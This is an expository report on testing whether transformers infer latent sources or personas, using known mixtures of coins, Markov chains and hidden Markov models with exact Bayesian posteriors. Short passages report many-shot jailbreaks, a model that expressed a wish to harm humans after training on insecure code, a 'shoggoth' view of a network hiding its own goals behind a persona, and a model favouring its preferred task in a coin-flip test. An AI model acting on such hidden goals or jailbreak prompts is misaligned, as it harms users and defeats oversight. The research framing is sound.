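# Testing latent inference in transformers trained on known mixtures of generative processes

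## Why persona inference needs cases with known answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm runs the network over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

This procedure never refers to authors, but what comes next in a text depends heavily on who is writing it. A chemist and a conspiracy theorist, for example, may begin a sentence about tap water with the same five words and end it quite differently. Some researchers therefore think that large language models predict text partly by inferring who, or what kind of character, is producing it. This is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows what the correct inference would be. So researchers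 also train small networks on artificial sequences from sources they have designed, where they can calculate the correct inference and compare the network's behavior with it.

The networks in question are mostly transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something and adds the result back. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its entries activations. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier positions. By the last layer, the vector at the current position holds whatever the network has gathered from the context, and a final step turns it into next-token probabilities. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) mostly uses six-layer transformers whose vectors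 have 128 entries. These models are tiny by commercial standards and small enough to train many times.

### The persona hypothesis

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) notes that the field often uses the word "persona" but defines it vaguely. The paper ties the term to the process that generates the text, defining a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, provided that persona and situation together predict what they write. Because the persona helps predict the text, inferring it would help a network trained only to predict text.

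The hypothesis borrows its vocabulary from Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability of each persona before any text has appeared. The likelihood is the probability that a given persona would have produced the text so far. Multiply the two for each persona, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probability of each persona given the text. The persona hypothesis then reads:

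$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{personas}} p(\text{next token} \mid \text{persona, context}) \; p(\text{persona} \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the persona posterior. Suppose the context makes the chemist 80% likely and the conspiracy theorist 20% likely. If the chemist would write "safe" next with probability 0.5 and the conspiracy theorist with probability 0.05, the predicted probability of "safe" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. Yan and colleagues use an equation of the same form for their artificial data, with a hidden "task" in place of the persona.

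If people produced a corpus by first picking a persona and then writing in it, the formula holds for that corpus by elementary probability, regardless of what any network does. The hypothesis is that a trained network computes something like the right-hand side. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) explains why training pushes networks towards this. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. For any fixed context, the prediction with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the true conditional distribution, which equals the posterior-weighted average when a hidden variable generated the data. The theorem holds for every architecture, so it doesn't establish whether a real network, with finite size and finite data, reaches this ideal prediction, or how.

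Researchers disagree about whether real models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in the prompt. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites work on both sides.

### Who holds it, and with what reservations

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent behind a text, and that these representations causally drive the models' predictions. On this account, beliefs about vaccines, for example, belong only to the particular writers a network models and not to the network as a whole, which was trained on text by people who disagree. In the same year, the pseudonymous author janus proposed thinking of such a network as a simulator and of the characters in its output as the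 things it simulates, much as a physics program can compute the path of a falling rock without being a rock.

The fullest recent account of persona inference is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which credits the underlying idea to Andreas, janus and several others. To make an AI assistant, developers first pre-train a network on a broad corpus, then post-train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the formal version of the theory, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each post-training example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the rewarded reply and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas, which is further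 conditioned on the context of a particular conversation. The theory also offers an explanation of many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On this account, the examples provide overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

The theory contains two kinds of updating. One happens during post-training and changes the network's parameters. The other happens within a single context, with the parameters fixed. The formula above describes the second kind. Experiments that train a small transformer once on artificial sources and then follow its predictions along a sequence provide evidence about updating in context, but little evidence about whether post-training resembles Bayes' rule.

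Marks and his co-authors call it an open question whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything an AI assistant does, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien network with its own goals that wears the persona as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system, a neutral engine in which the simulated character supplies all the goals. Between them is the "router" view, in which the network acquires a simple mechanism in post-training that picks personas to serve a goal no single persona has.

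One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest form of the theory, in which a post-trained model is still just a predictor with extra conditioning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it disprefers, and had the model continue the user's text. In the example they print, it continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the pre-trained model typically split close to evenly. A pure predictor of what users write should not favour the Assistant's preferred outcome in a coin toss. They offer an explanation compatible with personas, that the Assistant's traits leak into other text, but judge the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning somewhat too strong. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*,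 a shorter account for general readers, raises the concern that AI systems may become less persona-like as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model infers a persona" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The weakest reading is that the model *predicts as if* it held a posterior, which is a claim only about inputs and outputs. Agarwal and colleagues call a model functionally Bayesian if its next-token probabilities match the formula at every position. They add that with ordinary models, even behaviour that looks Bayesian gives no direct way to confirm that the internal computation follows Bayes' rule. A large enough lookup table from contexts to correct predictions would also match the formula.

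A stronger reading is that the model's activations *encode* the posterior. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They run the network on many sequences, record the activation vector $h$ at some layer and position, and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ best approximates a known quantity, such as the posterior at that position. If the fitted map also works on new sequences, the quantity is linearly readable from the activations. Fitting the probe requires known values of the posterior, and nobody has these for the persona posterior of a real document.

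The strongest reading is that the computation *uses* the encoding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with an old philosophical idea of representation as carrying information, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. But a thermometer carries that information even if the heating isn't connected to it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023) that rules out such cases by requiring the system to use the information in its activations to perform its task. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the encoded quantity inside the running network and checks whether the predictions change as they should.

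### What is missing in ordinary text

Computing a persona posterior for a web page requires the full set of personas, the prior over them, and the probability that each would write that page. None of these is available. It is not even clear how to count the personas, because a novelist, the narrator and a character quoting her mother are all in some sense producing the same sentence.

A model's predictions alone don't show whether it infers personas. Suppose two personas are equally likely given the context, and one would write a certain token with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The mixture gives that token a probability of 0.5, but so does a model that has learned only an average writer. Longer texts help, because a model that infers personas should shift its predictions as evidence comes in, but judging whether it has shifted by the right amount requires the correct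 posterior. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) makes the general point that without an exact answer for comparison, nobody can measure how far a model's implicit posterior over hypotheses is from the optimum.

The missing prior also weakens some of the best-known evidence for personas. Other researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming requests went on to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues read this as inference because inserting vulnerabilities into code is evidence of malice, so the training raised the probability of a malicious Assistant. They may well be right, but if nearly all the insecure code in the corpus came from careless, well-meaning programmers, a good Bayesian would stay fairly confident that the Assistant is harmless. A model that remained friendly after the same training would then have seemed to support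 the theory too. One could object that the training examples look deliberate rather than careless, but that objection relies on an estimate of how often each kind of author writes such code, which nobody has measured.

### What a known mixture supplies

In a known mixture, the experimenter designs several generative processes, called sources or components, and fixes the proportions in which they occur. For each training sequence, the experimenter draws one source at random, uses it to generate the whole sequence, and does not include the source's label in the training data. The experimenter therefore knows the set of sources, the prior and the likelihoods, and the posterior follows from them by Bayes' rule.

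Andreas included a small example, an imagined encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on them, without author labels. A linear model could then predict the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

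In a known mixture, one can calculate the best possible accuracy and compare the probe's 98% with it. Assume that the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, that authors pick from them at random, and that each token is one proposition. An O-type author will then produce five in a row from the same set one time in sixteen, and a perfect reasoner will wrongly guess A or B. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the perfect reasoner errs about 2% of the time. On those assumptions, the network's state was about as informative as it could be. If a probe on real authors scored 98%, there would be no known maximum to compare it with.

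Andreas also intervened on the network by starting it from the average state for A-type articles. It then wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time and as an O-type author otherwise. This is evidence that the network uses the author information in its state, but the intervention is coarse because it replaces the entire state, including anything else the state contains. Both results also concern the author's identity, and encoding a posterior requires more than that. After a single A-type proposition, under the assumptions above, the activations should yield two-thirds for A and one-third for O, and the predictions should follow those weights.

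Researchers often give their sources more structure by using hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM has a handful of internal states. At each step it moves between them with fixed probabilities and emits a token whose probability depends on the state or the move, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses an HMM with three states and sequences of ten tokens. The best possible prediction requires computing a posterior over the three states, then using it to weight each state's next-token probabilities in an average. This is the persona formula with states in place of personas. The posterior over hidden states given the tokens so far is called the belief state. The source is a closer analogue of a persona than an HMM's state is, because the source stays fixed for the whole sequence while the state can change at every token.

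Some researchers have begun to build known answers into more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a 2026 paper, describes a corpus, generated by a larger language model, in which a hidden variable moves around a ring of eight states. As a control, the researchers trained another model on text where the variable jumped to any other state with equal probability. The control model also inferred the current state reasonably well, because every token carried some evidence about it, and enough tokens together identified it. But only the model trained on the ring arranged the eight states internally in ring order.

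## Building a mixture and calculating the exact posterior

To build a known mixture, an experimenter first writes each source as an HMM. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes an HMM by one matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

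One of their examples is the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, one for each step of the cycle. A fair coin with sides 0 and 1 is an even simpler HMM. It has a single state, and its matrix for each token is the number ½.

To mix the two, the experimenter places their matrices as blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix and fills the rest with zeros. With the states in the order $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$, coin, this gives:

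$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third row of each matrix is the random step: from $S_R$ the process emits either token with probability ½ and returns to $S_0$. The zeros that separate the coin from the other states keep every sequence inside the source that began it. (Nonzero entries there would let a sequence switch sources partway, as a page of dialogue does.)

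The experimenter then sets the proportions by giving each source a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and multiplies each source's starting distribution by its weight. If the weights are equal and the zero-one-random process is equally likely to start at any step, the starting vector is (⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½).

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) calls this construction a nonergodic composition. *Way More than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2026) informally defines a process as ergodic if one sufficiently long sequence is enough to estimate its statistics. A mixture of different sources is not ergodic. For example, suppose half of all sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a fair coin. Across the whole dataset, 65% of flips are heads, but any one long sequence will have about 80% or about 50% heads and provide no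 information about the other coin. Shai and colleagues similarly suggest treating the different users represented in a language model's training data as disconnected ergodic parts of one nonergodic process.

### The belief update

Imagine an observer who has the matrices and the starting vector but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief $\eta$ is a row vector with one probability for each hidden state of each source. After a token $x$ it becomes

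$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $T^{(x)}$ scales the probability of each state by its chance of emitting $x$ and moves the result to wherever the process would go next. The denominator adds up what remains, which is the probability the observer had given to $x$ before seeing it. Dividing by it makes the new belief add up to one.

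In a mixture this update has a simple internal structure. Write the belief as $(w_1 b_1, w_2 b_2, \dots)$, where $w_i$ is the weight on source $i$ and $b_i$ is a distribution over that source's own states. The starting vector has this form by construction. Since $T^{(x)}$ consists of separate blocks, the multiplication turns each $w_i b_i$ into $w_i b_i T_i^{(x)}$, without mixing in anything from the other blocks. The entries of $b_i T_i^{(x)}$ add up to

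$$p_i(x) = b_i T_i^{(x)} \mathbf{1}$$

which is the probability of $x$ if source $i$ is active, given the tokens so far. Dividing $b_i T_i^{(x)}$ by $p_i(x)$ makes it a proper distribution again, and the factor $p_i(x)$ goes to the weight:

$$b_i' = \frac{b_i T_i^{(x)}}{p_i(x)} \qquad\qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i\, p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

The new belief is again a weight for each source times a belief within that source, so the split holds at every position in every sequence. The within-source belief $b_i$ evolves exactly as if source $i$ were the only one in existence. The other sources enter only through the sum in the denominator, which is the same for all of them and cancels in any comparison:

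$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'} = \frac{w_i}{w_j} \cdot \frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}$$

Adding a third source to a mixture of two lowers both their weights but does not change the odds between them. If a source could not have produced $x$, then $p_i(x) = 0$ and its weight becomes zero for the rest of the sequence.

The denominator $\sum_j w_j p_j(x)$ is also the best possible next-token prediction. It has the same form as the persona formula, with sources in place of personas. Ray and colleagues use the split to predict the geometry of a trained transformer's activations.

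When the sources are Markov chains, the observer has to infer which source generated the sequence but doesn't need to calculate a within-source belief. The next token depends only on the current one, so the state is always visible. Yan and colleagues use sources of this type.

The calculation above assumes an observer who already has the correct sources and proportions, which a network lacks when training starts. Shai and colleagues point out that prediction involves two separate inferences, first learning the structure that generates the data and then working out from a finite context which state that structure is in. The calculation is exact for the second inference but assumes that the first is complete.

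### Two coins

One example is a mixture of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 and the fair coin, with equal prior weights. Each coin has one state, so the belief is just the two source weights.

| Flips so far | Weight on the 0.8 coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| H | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| H, H | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| H, H, T | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| H, H, T, H | 0.62 | 0.69 |

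For the last row, the 0.8 coin produces H, H, T, H with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, and the fair coin produces it with probability 0.0625. The weight on the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0625) = 0.62, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.69. The order of the flips doesn't matter here, since the formula uses only the numbers of heads and tails.

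The logarithm of the odds is easier to follow over a long sequence because each flip adds to or subtracts from it. Heads adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in favour of the 0.8 coin, and tails subtracts ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. One tail cancels almost two heads, which is why the third flip in the table brought the odds nearly back to their starting value.

When the 0.8 coin is active, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats per flip. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fair coin from the 0.8 coin, a standard measure of how quickly data from one distribution provide evidence against another. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, which take about 24 flips to accumulate on average. When the fair coin is active, the average gain is 0.22 nats per flip, and reaching 99 to 1 in its favour takes about 21 flips.

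Individual sequences vary a lot around these averages. After 24 flips of the 0.8 coin, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.7 nats, so the odds for the correct coin are only about 7 to 1 in a sequence one standard deviation below average, and about 1,500 to 1 in a sequence one standard deviation above. Some sequences will favor the wrong coin for a while, and a correct predictor should favor it too, so it is better to compare a network with the posterior for each sequence than with the true source.

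### A source with hidden states

Comparing the zero-one-random process with the fair coin requires both parts of the belief. Suppose we start from the vector above and observe the tokens 1, 1, 0.

| Tokens so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Coin | Weight on the process | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
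| 1, 1 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The first 1 carries no information about the source, because both sources start with a 1 half the time. But it does change the belief about which state the process is in. The 1 came either from $S_1$, which always emits it, or from $S_R$, which emits it half the time, so the process is now in $S_R$ with probability ⅔ and in $S_0$ with probability ⅓.

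If the process is active, the second 1 must have come from the random step, so the process is now in $S_0$. The second 1 had probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ under the process and ½ under the coin, so the weight on the process falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The third token is a 0, which the process always emits from $S_0$ and the coin emits half the time. This doubles the odds on the process and raises its weight to 0.57. A third 1 would have reduced the weight to zero, since the process never produces three 1s in a row.

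From here on, the evidence from each token depends on the phase of the cycle. If the process is active, two of every three tokens double its odds and the random one leaves them unchanged, and the odds pass 99 to 1 on the thirteenth token. If the coin is active, each token at those two positions in the cycle has an even chance of contradicting the process and permanently ruling it out.

The mixture also has more reachable beliefs than its parts. Ray and colleagues count only seven for an observer of the zero-one-random process alone. Adding the coin makes the number infinite, because the weight on the process can keep rising. The experimenter can't list them all in advance, but can calculate the exact belief for any particular sequence with one matrix multiplication per token.

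### Choosing how the sources differ

The choice of sources determines how hard the inference is and what a success would mean. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) includes a mixture in which both sources produce filler words and an occasional "Mr.", which one source follows with "Dursley" and the other with "Wonka". The first "Dursley" or "Wonka" identifies the active source. A mixture with distinct alphabets like this one tests whether a network can find a clue and carry it forward, but barely tests whether it can weigh weak evidence.

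Sources that share an alphabet may still forbid different sequences. Crutchfield mixes a source that never emits two 0s in a row with one that never emits two 1s in a row. The first repeated token identifies the source. Until then, the tokens alternate, and the posterior weights return to the prior after every second token, however long the alternation lasts. The latest token is enough to predict either source alone, but no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough to predict the mixture. A network that looked back only a few positions would do well on each source separately but fail on some sequences from the mixture.

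Forbidden sequences can also make one source easier to rule out than the other. In another of Crutchfield's examples, one source emits only 1s and the other is a fair coin. A single 0 proves that the coin is active, but no finite run of 1s can rule the coin out. With an even prior, ten 1s raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the all-1s source, but the eleventh symbol could still be a 0.

Inference is most gradual when the sources allow all the same sequences and differ only in how probable they make each one, as with the two coins. Ray and colleagues' main experiment uses two versions of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The versions have equal weights and different parameters, but they share an alphabet, so no single token identifies the source.

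How gradual the inference is depends on the divergence between the sources, and it makes sense to choose this together with the context length. After $t$ tokens from source $i$, the average log-odds in its favour over source $j$ are roughly

$$\ln \frac{w_i}{w_j} + t D$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the prior weights and $D$ is the average divergence per token. (For coins this is exact. For sources with memory, $D$ is a long-run average.) *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024), which concerns fitting such mixtures to data, gives a related bound that suggests accuracy improves exponentially with sequence length.

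Ray and colleagues' sequences are 127 tokens long after a start marker. With coins of 0.8 and 0.5, the source would usually be clear within the first few dozen tokens, leaving little inference to test in most of the sequence. With coins of 0.55 and 0.5, the divergence is only 0.005 nats. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 then takes about 900 flips, and 127 flips bring the average odds to just under 2 to 1.

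Learning to distinguish similar sources also reduces a network's loss less. For coins with heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a predictor that ignores the source and always gives heads its average probability has a loss 0.051 nats per flip higher than one that knows which coin is active. For coins with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.5, the difference is 0.0013 nats, about forty times smaller. A network may therefore fail to separate the second pair because doing so would barely reduce its loss, even if it is capable of learning the distinction.

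### The number of sources and the prior

The observer's uncertainty about which source is active eventually shrinks exponentially when there are only a few sources, but much more slowly when there are many similar ones, because another source is nearly always close to the true one. Riechers and colleagues calculate the effect for $N$ equally likely coins with biases evenly spaced between 0 and 1. As $N$ grows, the average extra loss from not knowing which coin is being flipped approaches $1/(2\ell)$ nats after $\ell$ flips, so doubling the context only halves it.

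More context can make predictions worse at first. If the coin drawn from this large collection is fair, the observer starts by giving heads a probability of ½, which matches the coin's true probability. After one head, the observer gives heads ⅔, and the expected loss on the next flip rises from 0.69 to 0.75 nats. This is still the correct inference, because most coins in the collection are biased. Performance on one source therefore depends on which others are in the mixture.

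*Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015) analyses the limiting case, in which the coin's bias comes from a continuous range and the posterior is a curve over that range. For long sequences the curve is approximately normal, with variance inversely proportional to the number of flips, so the observer estimates the bias more and more precisely but never identifies it exactly.

Updating each source separately keeps very large finite mixtures manageable. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) uses 8,192 randomly generated HMMs with 128 hidden states each and a shared vocabulary of 16 tokens. The stacked belief has 1,048,576 entries, so multiplying it by a full matrix would take about a trillion multiplications per token. Separate updates take about 134 million.

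When a mixture has many sources, researchers usually draw them at random and must then be careful about which posterior they call exact. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) trains on mixtures of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) samples $M$ chains from a continuous distribution and generates all training sequences from them, so the exact posterior for the training data covers only those $M$ chains. An observer who expected a new chain from the continuous distribution for each sequence would reach a different posterior from the same tokens, and a network might resemble either posterior.

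Most of these choices are compatible with equal weights, the simplest prior. But equal weights cancel out of Bayes' rule, so a network that compared only the likelihoods would give the same answers as one that had also learned how common each source is. With uneven weights, their predictions differ. If the 0.8 coin produces 90% of sequences, the correct first prediction for heads is 0.77, while a network that treats the coins as equally common will give 0.65.

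An uneven prior also makes the rare source slower to identify. If the 0.8 coin produces only 1% of sequences, it takes about 24 flips on average to reach even odds, and about 48 to reach 99 to 1 in its favour. The network also has few training sequences from that coin, so if it predicts the coin's flips badly, it may never have learned the coin's bias properly, even if it weighs the evidence correctly.

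## Training on the mixture and checking the predictions

The experimenter trains a transformer to predict the next token in sequences from the mixture. The first check uses only the transformer's outputs. The experimenter computes its average loss at each position on new sequences and compares it with the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve there.

The exact predictor, which weights each source's prediction by its posterior probability, sets this minimum. Suppose that after some context it gives token $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, while the network gives it $P(x)$. The network's expected loss splits into two parts:

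$$-\sum_x Q(x)\ln P(x) \;=\; -\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x) \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the exact prediction, the randomness that no predictor can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact prediction and the network's, which is zero if they assign the same probability to every token and positive otherwise. Its average over contexts of a given length is the network's excess loss at that position. If the excess loss is zero at every position, the network makes the exact prediction after every context the mixture can produce.

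For an equal mixture of the 0.8 coin and the fair coin, the lowest possible loss is 0.647 nats on the first flip and 0.643 on the second. It then falls towards 0.597, the average loss when the active coin is known. A network whose loss stays at 0.647 has learned how common heads are overall but does not use the earlier flips. A network that predicts only the first few flips badly has a very different loss curve, but the two networks might have similar average losses over the whole sequence.

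### Why the loss falls with context

When the statistics of the data don't depend on position, the lowest possible loss cannot rise as the context grows, because a predictor can always ignore the extra tokens. Training adds up the losses at all positions, so a network reduces the total by using earlier tokens wherever they carry information about later ones. In a mixture, earlier tokens usually carry such information because one source generates the whole sequence. Riechers and colleagues conclude that successful next-token training is enough to explain in-context learning, in which predictions improve with context while the parameters stay fixed.

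*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from data compression. One way to compress a sequence is to encode each token using a predictor fitted to the tokens before it. A token with predicted probability $p$ then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the compressed length equals the summed next-token loss. This total is small only if the predictions become good after a few tokens, so training favors networks that learn quickly from context.

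Inferring the source can reduce loss substantially even with two coins. If the two sources are equally likely, not knowing which is active adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the exact predictor's total loss over a sequence of any length. In the example above, a predictor that ignores the source incurs an extra 0.051 nats per flip, or 6.4 nats over 127 flips.

### An early experiment with five HMMs

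GPT-3 could complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it specifically to learn from such lists. To explain this, Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the typical structure of a short biography, and that the model infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Their concepts are what this report calls sources, and their training distribution is a mixture of HMMs.

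A list of examples is an odd document, however, since biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can survive this mismatch. Their prompts contain $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, all generated from one concept $\theta^*$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. As $n$ grows, the exact predictor's top choice becomes the most probable correct answer, provided that every other concept $\theta$ satisfies

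$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ in one example, summed over its tokens. The right side bounds how much the unnatural joins between examples can distort the predictions. Longer examples carry more evidence, which makes the condition easier to meet. Under further assumptions, if some concepts are too similar to meet it, the remaining error still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

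The proof requires the prompt's concept to be one of the training concepts. The delimiter must come only from certain hidden states and must not be much more likely under one concept than another. Examples must begin roughly as text usually does after a delimiter, and the true concept must allow every transition between hidden states. The proof also assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly, so only an experiment can establish whether a trained transformer behaves as the theorem predicts.

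Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC from a uniform mixture of five HMMs. It has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Transformers trained on it became more accurate as the prompt included more examples and as the examples got longer. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time and a 16-layer transformer 85%. When they trained on only one of the HMMs, extra examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed on prompts from HMMs outside the training mixture.

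Accuracy is a less strict test than excess loss, because a network can rank the right token first while giving it the wrong probability. The prompts lie far from the training distribution, so errors on them barely affect the training loss. An LSTM, a recurrent network, had a slightly higher loss on held-out documents than the 16-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but reached 96% accuracy on the prompts. A low loss on the mixture is therefore weak evidence of how well a network predicts in contexts that the mixture rarely produces.

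### Many coins, and Dursley or Wonka

Riechers and colleagues calculated the lowest possible loss at each position for several processes and compared it with the loss of transformers during training. As training progressed, the transformers' loss approached the calculated minimum.

One experiment used $N$ coins, the $n$-th of which lands heads with probability $n/(N+1)$, so three coins have biases of ¼, ½ and ¾. As explained earlier, an observer who expects a coin from such a collection should at first get worse at predicting a fair coin. When $N$ is very large, the exact predictor gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$ after $k$ heads in $\ell$ flips. Its expected loss on a fair coin peaks at 0.765 nats after two flips, then falls slowly back towards its starting value. The trained transformers' loss also rose and then fell. This rise is better evidence of latent inference than a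 steady decline would be, because it occurs only if the network's predictions reflect the other coins in the training data.

Averaged over all the coins, the loss falls from the start and, for large $N$, approaches ½ nat. In the transformers, the extra loss from not knowing the coin's bias showed the $1/(2\ell)$ decline described earlier. This extra loss is part of the lowest possible loss, so even a perfect network would have it.

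Riechers and colleagues found that the fit depended on a special token at the beginning of each sequence. Without it, transformers with two and five layers were both far off at the first few positions. A gap at early positions may therefore come from a quirk of the architecture rather than from how the network weighs evidence.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested more directly whether a network learns the prior. They trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 in equal proportions, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On the same test sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact predictors for these two priors was 2.290 bits, which agrees to well within the sampling error of 0.015 bits.

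In the "Dursley or Wonka" mixture, a single name reveals the source. Riechers and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this mixture and measured the loss on the names alone. The network's predictions were uncertain at the first name and highly confident after it had seen one. The researchers attribute this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. After "Mr. Wonka" has appeared once, an induction head raises the probability of "Wonka" at the next "Mr." Copying the earlier name in this way amounts to identifying the source. It would be pointless in a single book about Mr. Dursley, because the name would never be in doubt.

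The transformer's loss on the names dropped suddenly during training. Other researchers had linked such drops to the formation of induction heads. But Riechers and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, whose architecture can't implement induction heads, and its loss dropped suddenly too. By the end of training, the two networks had nearly the same loss at every position. So the sudden drop is poor evidence that the transformer formed an induction head, even if it did form one.

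### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call their experiments "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the controlled conditions in which engineers test aircraft. In one task, every sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees some pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The exact predictor gives equal probability to every output that hasn't yet appeared, so the entropy of its prediction falls from 4.3 bits at the first pair to 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, far too many to memorise.

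A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the divergence between the full distributions, because different distributions can have the same entropy. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has the same entropy as one that lands heads 20% of the time, so a network could be confident in the wrong outcome and still match the correct entropy. The divergence was about 0.0008 nats on new inputs. An MLP, a network without attention or recurrence, had an entropy error of 1.85 bits on the same task, even though it received the entire context as input.

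A network can match the exact predictor without representing any mapping. The posterior covers a huge number of mappings, but the correct prediction depends only on which outputs have already appeared, so the network can simply assign zero probability to those outputs and equal probability to the rest.

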